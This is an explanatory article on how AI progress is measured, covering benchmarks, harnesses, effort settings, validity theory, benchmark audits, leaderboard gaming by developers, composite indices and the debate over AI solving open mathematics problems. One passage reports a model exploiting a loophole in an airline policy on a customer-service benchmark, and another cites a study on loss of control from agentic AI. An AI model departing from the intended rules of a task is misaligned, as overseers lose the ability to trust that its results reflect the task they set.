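# Choosing metrics for AI progress and capability

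## What it means to measure AI progress

Measuring AI progress means putting numbers on what AI systems can do and tracking how those numbers change as new systems appear. Most of the numbers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. A system's score is usually the percentage of tasks it completes correctly. Forecasters, regulators, buyers and safety evaluators use these scores for different decisions.

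### What goes into a score

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OSWorld tests whether a system can carry out tasks in a full operating system through the screen, mouse and keyboard that a person would use. The 72.6% is the result for a particular model, task set version, harness, effort setting, judge and date.

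The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a task. On a computer-use test, it sends the model screenshots and carries out the clicks the model returns. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, is another example. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent (a system that acts step by step toward a goal) means evaluating the model and the harness together. OpenAI updated its own harness, Codex, alongside GPT-6 Astra, so the 1.9-fold speedup it reported on another benchmark, Mind2Web, comes from both changes.

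Effort is the amount of computation a model may use on a task, not counting its training. Developers offer it as a setting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has five levels, from "low" to "max", according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked one model for the same drawing, a pelican riding a bicycle, at several levels. The drawing cost 11.55 cents at "high", 17.70 cents at "xhigh" and 88.71 cents at "max".

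In OSWorld, scripts check the files, application settings and databases that the system leaves behind when it finishes. Other benchmarks need human graders. In the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real projects from freelancing platforms, they compare the AI system's work with a human professional's. When answers are hard to check automatically and human graders cost too much, evaluators often use another language model as the judge. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises checking such a judge against human verdicts on a sample of answers.

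The date matters because what a model's name refers to can change. The Network warns that companies hosting the same model may serve it with materially different capabilities, so evaluators should record the provider, the model version and every setting. Safeguards can also affect which model answers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one underlying model, but Fable has extra protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When independent organizations tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, some of their prompts were refused or sent to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI. In November, OpenAI compared its GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a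 test of multistep professional work, and noted that Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model was used, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

Chance also affects scores, because a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will succeed at least once in three independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.25³, about 98% (called pass@3), and all three times with probability 0.75³, about 42% (pass^3). A programmer who can discard bad attempts may care about pass@3, while a company whose agent deals with customers will care about pass^3. The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty, and small differences between scores are often noise. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a benchmark of scientific research workflows, Claude Opus 5 scored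 29.0% in Anthropic's own tests and 30.0% on the public leaderboard, which uses Claude Code and three attempts per task. The software vendor Vellum, which reproduced Anthropic's table, puts the standard error at 3.5 to 4.5 points per model.

### From a score to an ability

People usually look at benchmark scores to learn about a construct, the quality the test is meant to measure, such as coding skill or the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects its construct. Even the result on a single task can misrepresent the construct. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem on τ2-bench, which simulates customer service, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. By Anthropic's account, its solution was better for the customer than the expected one.

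Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, weakens that link. MMLU, for years one of the most common benchmarks, consists of multiple-choice academic questions. *How Do You Measure AI?*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that a model trained on the questions and answers has an advantage unrelated to its knowledge of the subjects. Test makers respond by restricting access to their material. The US standards agency NIST opened an evaluation program in July 2026 with datasets that developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, publishes full logs of many of its tests but blocks bots so that the logs do not accidentally end up in training data.

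Benchmarks also become less useful as systems improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix reported bugs in Python software, and a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that language models had gone from 40% to more than 80% on this benchmark in a single year. GPT-6 Astra's launch scores included 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A later model that also scores 100% on ExploitBench may be equally good or far better, but the benchmark has no tasks that would show the difference.

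One way around the limits of single tests is to estimate a latent ability, an unobserved quantity inferred from a system's results on many tasks. Examiners do something similar when they judge a student's mathematics from several exams of unequal difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies this method to AI models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark results into one such estimate. The estimate depends on the quality of those results. Part of the *Rosetta Stone* data comes from outside sources that generally did not run every model in the same harness, so a model can seem more able because its harness was better. Even on one benchmark, a score can differ from ability. NIST's report AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from "generalized accuracy", the expected accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and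 shows the difference with data from 22 models.

### Four meanings of progress

"Progress" can refer to four different changes: higher scores, a lower cost for the same result, a wider range of tasks that one system can handle, and more useful work done by AI systems in the world.

The highest score and the cost of reaching a given score can move separately. On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Sol scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several evaluations. It matched GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship, at about 15% of the cost per task, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Sol would not appear on a chart of the highest score to date, but with its release the cost of reaching 57 had fallen nearly sevenfold in about two months.

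A combined score can hide a weakness in one field behind a strength in another, so we can't determine from either chart how wide Sol's range is. Sol trails GPT-6.2 Astra by about five points on the overall index, but by one point on Artificial Analysis's robotics test and, according to OpenAI, by half a point on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0. A buyer who needs a model to run robots would see almost no difference between the two, though the difference might be large for other uses.

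OpenAI said that Sol lets users complete more tasks on the same paid plan, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* attributes to better results with fewer output tokens, the fragments of text by which developers meter use. That claim is about how much use the plan buys. Whether users finish more work, and whether the work is any good to them, depends on what happens after the model answers. Lydia Chilton, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Communications of the ACM that a model can write a sales email that looks right, but testing the text does not reveal whether the recipient replied. In August 2026, after years of steep gains in benchmark scores, Epoch AI's polling still found that people who use AI at work mostly use it for only part of a task.

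### Who needs the measure

That polling result appears in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), which lists what the group hopes to learn from tests. Different people care about different questions, and the same score can be a good guide to one question and a poor guide to another.

Forecasters want to know how fast capabilities are growing and whether the pace is changing. Epoch AI considers trends in the ECI very useful for detecting an acceleration, but it also asks why scores on nominally different subjects rise together in the first place. There may be a general factor behind them, somewhat like IQ in people. Or developers may simply work on every subject at once, for instance by buying training data for each, in which case the common trend has no deeper cause and could break if their priorities changed. Several other questions on the list bear on the future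 as well:

- whether AI can do AI research, which could speed up everything else;
- whether it can come up with new ideas;
- how well skills from training carry over to unfamiliar tasks;
- how much a system gains from thinking longer. Experiments so far tend to show logarithmic gains at best, so that each equal step up in performance requires a multiplication of the computation.

Regulators have to decide which systems call for rules or intervention, and they need evidence that will hold up if challenged. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several key provisions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and requires evaluations to show, among other things, that their results carry over to real-world conditions. Epoch AI's question about the gap between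 leading and trailing models also matters to governments for geopolitical reasons, since it covers the gaps between the United States and China and between closed models and those whose weights anyone can download.

A buyer has the narrower problem of deciding which system to use for a given job, or whether to use one at all. Epoch AI's list of questions starts with "Can AI do my job?", followed by whether AI is advancing in fields where it could soon have a large economic effect. General benchmarks help buyers draw up a shortlist but do little to settle the choice. An employer who screens job applications with AI may want to avoid missing strong candidates or to keep unqualified ones out, and a system that is best at one of these may be poor at the other. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists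 among the readers of evaluations, therefore sets out a method for building tests around an organization's own goals.

Safety evaluators ask what a system could do at its most capable, because they have to judge whether it is safe to release and with what safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups tests by the level of risk they help to establish, with separate sets for "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities. Tests under everyday settings are the most useful to an ordinary buyer, but they can hide a dangerous ability that a better prompt or more effort would bring out. Epoch AI asks whether AI can learn on the fly, a pressing question for safety evaluators because a system that keeps improving through practice could surpass its results from tests before release. The group studies this by having models play a long, campaign-style board game repeatedly, and has so far seen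 little if any improvement between games.

Benchmarks will not answer every question about AI progress. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a discussion among Epoch AI staff, one participant granted that benchmarks may cover a shrinking share of what people want to know, but still called the present a golden age of benchmarking because there is more to test in more capable models.

### The first systematic trackers

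In 2017, two projects began systematically tracking the whole field of AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights organization, launched its AI Progress Measurement project on June 20. In *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, Peter Eckersley wrote that the project aimed to find the ratio of hype to real progress. EFF's motive was as much political as scientific, because it wanted to know which kinds of AI it should start engaging with on legal, political and safety questions.

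*Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) is a public notebook of data and code organized by problems, metrics and measurements. For example, image classification is a problem, accuracy on the ImageNet collection of pictures is a metric for it, and one algorithm's score at one time is a measurement. The notebook merges older collections, including the Swedish Computer Chess Association's history of chess programs and Katja Grace's study of algorithmic progress in six domains, and adds results on Atari games, speech recognition, translation and reading comprehension. Nearly all of the data show improving scores on separate tasks. The only metric for breadth is a coarse one, whether a single system can solve every other solved problem in the notebook, and Eckersley and Nasser marked it as unsolved. The project was active only during 2017, and the Electronic Frontier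 Foundation keeps the page as an archive.

The AI Index followed at the end of November, partly with data from EFF. Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived it because people who discussed AI were, as he put it, "flying blind". Its makers compared it to gross domestic product and the S&P 500 stock index, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017), and it tracked at least 18 measures. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) divides them into "how much" and "how good". Measures of the volume of activity included conference attendance, papers, course enrollment, investment and the number of active AI startups, which had grown 14-fold since 2000. Measures of technical performance covered abilities such as understanding images and proving theorems. An experimental "Vibrancy Index" combined academic and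 industrial trends into one figure for the field's liveliness. Activity is not progress in any of the four senses, because a field can attract money and students whether or not its systems improve, but it can help explain where later gains came from.

Unlike the EFF notebook, the Index lasted. Its 2019 edition tracked three times as many datasets as the previous one, and the series, now at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reached its seventh edition in 2024. According to the summary of the 2026 edition in Business Data Solutions' *AI Benchmarks*, success on OSWorld's computer tasks rose from 12% to about 66% in one year.

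## What makes a measure valid, and how existing benchmarks fare

AI systems' scores on OSWorld rose from 12% to about 66%. People may be wrong to infer from this that the systems have become much better at office work, even if the scripts scored every task correctly. Psychologists and educators have studied this kind of inference for decades, because exams and personality tests raise the same problem.

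### Validity as a property of an inference

According to *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a widely used handbook, define validity as how well theory and evidence support the conclusions people draw from scores and the ways they use them. A test is therefore valid only for particular conclusions and uses. A driving test can help show that someone drives safely without showing that they would make a good driving instructor.

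Older textbooks treated content, criterion and construct validity as separate qualities. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) describes the modern view, in which validity is a single concept assessed using different kinds of evidence. The old names remain useful for finding the weak point in a claim. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) introduced them to research on the fairness of computer systems and warned that validity is always a matter of degree. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply the same ideas to AI evaluation. Their method starts with the claim someone wants to make, then checks whether the benchmark supports it.

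A measure also has to be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when the thing it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Nobody's teaching changes that much in a year, so the ratings could hardly have been measuring it. But a reliable measure can still be invalid, as a bathroom scale would be if someone used it to measure height.

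### One claim and five kinds of evidence

Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, and its developer announces that the model reasons at graduate level.

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers the construct. Graduate scientists design experiments, weigh conflicting results and notice when an instrument is faulty, but a multiple-choice test covers little of this. It may also include irrelevant material, such as questions that only require remembering a boiling point. Jacobs and Wallach add that the scoring should reflect the structure of the construct. If the three subjects count equally, a model that scores 90% in each has the same average as one that scores 100% in biology and physics but 70% in chemistry. Whether both models reason at graduate level depends on what the phrase means.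 When people disagree about what a construct means, as they do about reasoning, Jacobs and Wallach ask test makers to state which meaning they are using.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. The developer's claim would gain support if models ranked in the same order on written exams that professors grade. The other measure has to be sound too. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, counts new arrests as new crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that count arrests, but they would all share the same error. Two science tests could likewise agree only because their questions come from the same textbooks.

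Discriminant validity means that scores do not track qualities outside the construct. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of social intelligence tests, which have troubled psychologists because their results correlate highly with those of mental alertness tests. On the science test, the likely confounders are memory and skill at multiple choice. An evaluator can check for multiple-choice skill by giving the model the answer options without the questions. With four options, guessing yields 25%, so a model that gets 50% must be picking up clues from the options or remembering them. *Measurement to Meaning* raises the same doubt about mathematics, where a high score may indicate broad reasoning ability or just practice at mathematics tests.

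Criterion validity concerns how a test's scores relate to something that matters outside the test. Jacobs and Wallach, who call a closely related idea predictive validity, describe a program that US health care providers used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future costs and treated high costs as a sign of great need. When researchers compared its predictions with patients' actual health, they found that Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same predicted costs, because Black patients had generated lower costs for comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients the program selected were Black. For the science claim, researchers might compare the model's scores with supervisors' ratings of its work in a laboratory. Trials on real work can provide such evidence.

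Consequential validity covers the effects of using the scores. If a university lets the model grade lab reports because of the 90% score, and the model overlooks mistakes that a graduate student would catch, the harm counts against that use of the score. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) borrows the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues but drops criterion and consequential validity. It grades studies on construct, content and external validity (whether a result holds in other settings), and a single failing grade makes a claim "speculative".

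The developer's claim needs support on all these points. A narrower claim, that the model will answer about 90% of similar questions correctly, needs little more than a reliable test and a representative sample of questions. The same points apply to measures other than percentages, such as time horizons, which rate AI systems by how long people take to do the tasks the systems can complete.

An inference can be weak even when its conclusion is true. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* warns that solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, doesn't show that a system reasons like a human expert, since expertise also takes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) notes that language models had achieved perfect olympiad scores by then and that researchers were applying them to unsolved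 problems. Some of those attempts succeeded, which is far better evidence of research ability than the olympiad scores were, but it doesn't make the earlier inference any stronger.

### The trouble with "general" benchmarks

AI benchmarks began as narrow tests. In the 1980s, the US defense research agency DARPA sponsored shared tests of speech recognition and machine translation, with public training data and a neutral referee. The validity of these tests was fairly easy to check, because people could compare them with the speech or text a system would handle in use.

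In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that the field then applied this method too broadly. ImageNet's creators claimed that it, for years the standard test of image recognition, had the most comprehensive coverage of "the image world". The creators of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks, presented them as tests of general-purpose language understanding. Raji and colleagues compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book. The museum is supposed to hold everything in the world, but its rooms cover arbitrary categories, such as carrots, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

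The comparison alone does not prove much, since every exam samples from a larger subject and some exams are good. The more serious objection is to how the tasks were chosen. Raji and colleagues would expect test makers who wanted to measure a general ability to choose tasks systematically or based on a theory of that ability, but the tasks look to them more like whatever was easily available to the team. A pollster can draw conclusions about a country from interviews with a thousand randomly chosen voters, but not from interviews with a thousand friends.

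Kearns (2026) is more hopeful in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a University of Oxford thesis. There are many mathematics benchmarks, each with its own defects, and combining them should improve the estimate of mathematical ability, just as measuring a table repeatedly improves the estimate of its length. This works to the extent that the defects are independent. Automatic benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with answers that a program can grade, so adding more of them will not correct for the mathematics they all leave out. Kearns also finds that existing statistical methods tend to extract supposed abilities that are stand-ins for model size, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

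### What the audits found

Several groups have reviewed benchmarks or their results in bulk. A 2020 analysis examined the metrics, the formulas that turn a system's outputs into a score, used for 3,867 results in the open repository Papers with Code. The large majority of these metrics could misrepresent performance. For example, if 95 of 100 scans show no tumor, a program that always answers "no tumor" is 95% accurate but never finds one. Metrics without these problems existed, but researchers rarely used them. The analysis predates today's language models, but accuracy is still the usual score on many benchmarks.

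*Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, is the largest review of language-model benchmarks. In it, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They found weaknesses in the definitions of what was being measured, the choice of tasks and the scoring. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

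That last figure matters because small leads are common. On a test of 200 questions, a model that scores 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 3 points if their errors are independent, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. Readers of the other 84% of papers would have to do this calculation themselves. However, the review judged benchmarks largely by what their makers wrote about them, so it may underrate benchmarks with good tasks but careless documentation. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies and evaluation groups publish outside conferences.

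*Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviews 52 studies and extracts 730 items of recommended practice. The studies define evaluation differently, some as a narrow performance test and others as an assessment of risks to society, but they agree that reporting is a weak area. The review leaves out agent testing because strategies for it have only recently begun to develop, so advice is least settled for the kind of system that many newer benchmarks test.

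### Faulty items and contamination

Some threats to validity are simple mistakes. Answer keys contain errors, and these limit what a high score can mean. If a 200-question test has ten wrong answers in its key, a model that is always right scores 95%. A model that scores 97% must have matched at least four of the wrong answers, either by luck, because it shares a misconception with the test's writers, or because it has seen the key.

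Replacing the answer key with a program that checks answers does not remove the problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that two of the 50 unsolved problems in the benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems had to be withdrawn in July 2026 because the checking programs would not have recognized correct solutions reliably enough. The benchmark's makers also estimate that 10 to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form. If so, the highest possible score is somewhere between 60 and 90%. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) points out that UQ, an earlier benchmark of unsolved questions from the website Stack Exchange, had brittle checks and some ambiguous questions.

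Contamination weakens discriminant validity, because the score partly measures memory. One way to look for it is to alter a question without changing its difficulty. Kearns cites several studies in which such changes, including new names in arithmetic problems and paraphrased questions, drastically shifted models' scores. These shifts don't prove that the models had memorized the original questions, since a skill can be fragile without contamination. Either explanation makes the original score a less reliable measure of mathematical ability.

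Test makers can also use dates to guard against plain memorization. *OpenFrontiers* includes 110 research questions that were still open at the start of 2026 and now have a known solution. For 85 of them, the solution is a proof or an explicit object that a computer has checked. Evaluators leave out the questions that a given model could have seen in training, based on when its training data end. Every new model has later training data, so the set of usable questions shrinks, and two models of different ages can be compared only on questions that neither could have seen. It can also be hard to establish whether a problem is open. In the wider collection behind the benchmark, 46% of the records have the status "unassessed".

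### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Carro and colleagues cite it in their framework for evaluations and connect it to a common confusion between the quality evaluators care about and the formula they use to measure it. Someone who treats the two as the same can no longer ask whether the formula measures the quality well.

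We can model the decay by writing a system's score as *s* = *a* + *t*, where *a* is the ability we want to measure and *t* is everything else that helps on the test, such as familiarity with the format or memorized items. When nobody is trying to raise *t*, it varies little between systems, so differences in *s* mostly reflect *a*. Once sales and investment depend on *s*, developers have a reason to raise whichever part is easier to raise, which is often *t*. Published scores then keep rising but contain less and less information about *a*.

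Developers can raise *t* without training anything, by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by having users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) showed that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their measured ratings differed only by chance, the highest rating would on average be about two standard errors above the true value. Real versions differ in quality, so picking the best one is partly legitimate, but a competitor that submits a single version doesn't get this boost from chance. The companies with the most models on the site also received the most data about what its voters like, which they could use in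 training.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to examine whether keeping test questions secret would help. Six imaginary developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds, while funders, a regulator and the press react to events. Language models play the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules determine their behavior in others. Each developer's system has a level of ability in six areas, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. A score on any of the 13 benchmarks is a weighted sum of these abilities plus noise, with weights specific to that benchmark. Customers' satisfaction depends on the same abilities, weighted by their needs. The study measures the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match that benchmark.

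In the runs with language models, making all 13 benchmarks private shrank the gap on ten and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. It widened because the simulation assumes that a private test does not weigh abilities exactly as the public version does. Suppose a public medical benchmark gives 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning. A system with 60 points in knowledge and 80 in reasoning then scores 0.65 × 60 + 0.35 × 80 = 67. If the private version weighs the two equally, the same system scores 70, although it is no more useful to a doctor. Systems in the simulation did end up stronger in reasoning than in knowledge, because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded reasoning more.

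Dave and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis to test on real leaderboards. They wrote the benchmark weights themselves, and when they kept the public weights and changed only the secrecy, the stable pattern disappeared. In the rule-based runs, 93 to 96% of the change in the gap came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, so secrecy barely changed what the developers built. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about whether secret tests discourage gaming. Evaluators can still check for the risk it identifies by giving both versions of a test to models older than either, which cannot have trained on the questions. If the models' relative scores differ between the versions, the versions probably measure somewhat different things.

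### Famous problems as a benchmark

AI companies increasingly use famous open problems in mathematics to demonstrate what their systems can do. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, objected in a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier.

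The medalists accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but they hold that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying it, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medalists write that companies often rush to announce their solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. If no mathematicians take up the ideas, understanding stops passing from one person to the next.

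This is partly an argument about criterion validity. Among human mathematicians, solving problems went together with a growing understanding of the subject, and the medalists doubt that this holds when a machine produces the solutions. Their argument is also about consequences. They believe that the race to solve problems as a benchmark damages mathematics itself, an objection that would apply even if the benchmark measured AI ability perfectly.

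More than 7,200 people had signed by September 16, but some prominent mathematicians declined. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but doesn't accept that understanding is the one proper goal. In his view, mathematicians range from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand, and he doesn't want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament is wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for output by counting papers and citations. In the same piece, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that what counts as understanding has changed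 before, for instance with computer-assisted proofs, and that true results have value even when nobody fully understands them.

Adamczewski and Bloom argue for using open problems as a measure. No complete solution to an open problem exists in the literature, so a model cannot have memorized one. Success also directly shows that AI can advance a field of research. With most benchmarks, someone still has to establish that the score predicts something useful, but solving an open problem is already part of the work people care about.

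They are as critical as Tao of the evidence from company announcements. Companies publish successes but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate, and outsiders rarely learn how much computation and human guidance went into a solution. Their benchmark fixes these conditions in advance. Bloom, who runs a website devoted to the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, selected 68 conjectures from the site that were still open in August 2026. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt and $300 to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none.

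Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets, brought the total to five, including a disproof of a conjecture that Erdős posed in 1931. The repeated attempts also give some idea of the model's reliability. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in only one of three.

The benchmark also has weaknesses, most of which Adamczewski and Bloom describe themselves. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, so a low score can reflect poor formalization instead of poor mathematics. The selection reflects the tastes of Erdős and Bloom, and seven of the problems concern a single topic, Sidon sets. A model can't memorize a full solution until someone publishes one, but evaluators then have to drop the problem for newer models. Even a new solution may draw heavily on the literature, since some open problems can be solved by a small variation on a known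 method that everyone had missed. Experts can need a long time to decide whether a proof contains a significant new idea.

Adamczewski and Bloom's view of understanding is closer to the medalists' than their defense of open problems might suggest. They expect the new proofs' effect on mathematics to depend on human experts working out the ideas in them, which had only begun when they wrote. They also note that their benchmark leaves out the search for good questions. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what the crucial lemmas (the intermediate results a proof relies on) should state is often much harder than proving them.

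## Combining many benchmarks into one number

A composite index is one number that summarizes a system's results on several benchmarks. One reason to build an index is that dozens of leaderboards are hard to follow at once. Another is Kearns's hope that the defects of separate tests will partly cancel out. The simplest method is a weighted average of the scores. The alternative is to use a statistical model to estimate a latent ability from the scores.

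### A weighted average: the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27. It averages nine evaluations in four categories, and each category makes up a quarter of the total. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the weights:

| Category | Evaluation | What a system has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce business documents from emails, spreadsheets and other files | 15% |
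| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across several business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes to open-source software that a maintainer would accept | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research workflows | 15% |
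| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts (10%) and avoid made-up answers (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

A system that improves by 10 percentage points on FrontierCode gains 1.5 index points. The same improvement on GDP.pdf is worth 0.5.

The combined number depends on how each benchmark is scored as well as on the weights in the table. For AA-Briefcase, judges compare pairs of submissions, and the comparisons yield an Elo rating, as in chess, rather than a percentage. Artificial Analysis converts the rating into a fraction with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000, cut off at 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest rating, 1812, which becomes 0.656 and contributes 9.8 of the 15 available points. If the firm divided by 1,500 instead of 2,000, every Elo lead would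 count a third more, even though the official weight would still be 15%. On AA-Omniscience, a system that declined every question would get the 5 points for avoiding made-up answers.

Small choices like these matter when the leaders are close. At the launch of version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points to GPT-6 Astra's 57. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond and 61% on CritPt, while GPT-6 Astra scored 64% and 72%. If the firm had left out HLE-Diamond and given its 10% weight to CritPt, Claude Opus 5.5 would have lost 0.7 points and GPT-6 Astra would have gained about 0.8, putting GPT-6 Astra slightly ahead. Neither set of weights is clearly correct.

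### How a revision changed the open-weight gap

Artificial Analysis has to revise the index as benchmarks saturate. In January 2026 it dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing, according to VentureBeat. Version 5 removed three more, added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, and replaced or updated others.

Under version 4.3, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was 3 points behind the leader. Under version 5, the gap was 12 points. The open-weight model in that comparison was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 46, but its weights were not yet public on the day of the announcement. The best models with released weights scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

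Part of the change arises because removing easy problems widens the score differences between strong models. For CritPt, the firm removed the 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Two models that both solve those 30 problems but differ by 10 percentage points on the remaining 40 differ by only 5.7 points on the full set. In the index as a whole, score differences between effort settings of the same model also widened. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest settings were 10 points apart in version 4.3 and 20 points apart in version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference rose from 20 to 29 points. If the open-weight gap had widened by the same factors, it would have grown from 3 points to between 4 and 6.

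The choice of tests probably accounts for much of the rest. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 31 percentage points on HLE-Diamond and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science. After weighting, these two gaps account for almost 7 of the 12 points, although the two tests make up only a quarter of the index. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%.

Test secrecy cannot explain the largest gaps, because they are on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public. One might suspect contamination because version 5 is the first in which most of the index (60%) rests on private test sets or held-out answers, and private tests would expose open-weight models that had trained more heavily on public ones.

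The Intelligence Index is supposed to reflect what people use AI for today, so its contents have to change, but measuring progress over time requires a fixed scale. On the day it released version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis therefore launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability over time "on one continuous scale". Running old models on the new tests would not work as a substitute. Most of the open-weight models that the firm tried on Terminal-Bench-Science scored under 10%, and models from 2023 would presumably all score near zero, however much they differed in capability.

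### A latent-ability model: the ECI

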